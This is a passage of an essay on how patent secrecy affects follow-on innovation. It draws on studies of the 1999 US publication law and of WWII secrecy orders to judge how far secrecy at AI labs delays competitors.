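A 1999 US law provides a much better test, because it changed when inventions became public without changing the inventions. Before the change, an applicant could keep a US patent application secret until the patent office granted it, which took about 3.5 years on average in 2000. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the office had to publish after 18 months, unless the applicant gave up foreign protection. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) estimates that this shortened secrecy by about two years, while the abstract of the 2023 journal version gives a figure of about 1.5 years.

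To deal with the passage of time, they compared 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with "twin" applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office had always published after 18 months. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = (\text{US}_{\text{after}} - \text{US}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Europe}_{\text{after}} - \text{Europe}_{\text{before}})$$

For example, if citations to US patents rose from 10 to 13 while citations to their European twins rose from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be two citations. Anything that made all inventions more popular over those years would affect both twins and cancel out. Neither R1 nor AlphaFold 2 has a twin of this kind.

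After the law took effect, US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years. The average wait for the first, third, fifth and seventh citation fell by 25% to 29%. Very similar patents also overlapped less, which suggests that fewer firms were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. The effects were largest in fields where many applicants had opted out of early publication, presumably because applicants there valued secrecy most.

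These estimates probably understate the effect, since the European twin had already made the invention public for anyone who looked abroad. The fields in which applicants valued secrecy most are the best guide to AI, because the leading labs now withhold nearly everything about their main models. But a citation shows only that a later invention was related to the earlier one, not that another firm had equalled it. A patent must also, by law, explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and few AI technical reports would meet that standard. The study is therefore good evidence that full disclosure speeds up followers, but its 25% to 29% can't be applied directly to the time a lab takes to catch up.

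### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The US patent office imposed much stricter secrecy during the war. From July 1940 it ordered about 11,200 applicants to keep their inventions secret, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disclosed one could eventually face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

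*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the secret patents received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same year and type. This is because officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, not because secrecy encouraged later inventors.

To get round this, Gross relied on the orders all ending at the same time. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with non-secret patents of the same year and type. Measured this way, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later.

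The difference came from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and it faded for later ones. For an invention from 1940, the secrecy order was still in force in those years. Other inventors did not build on the work while it was secret, but apparently did so afterward. Gross also found that new technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, so the orders seem to have kept the ideas out of public view.

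This was close to complete secrecy, because rivals usually could not see that the invention existed, whereas OpenAI demonstrated o1 publicly and withheld only the method. The orders also stopped inventors from selling their products freely, which may have discouraged follow-on work for reasons unrelated to information. Gross found that almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the large chemical company Du Pont.

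The 15% figure applies only to patents whose owners had no government contracts for war research. Gross found no detectable effect among contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and other trusted firms. Sharing may not fully explain this, because contractors also had the government as a customer. But if limited sharing was enough to remove the effect, secrecy at AI labs is likely to delay others even less, because their secrets leak much more.
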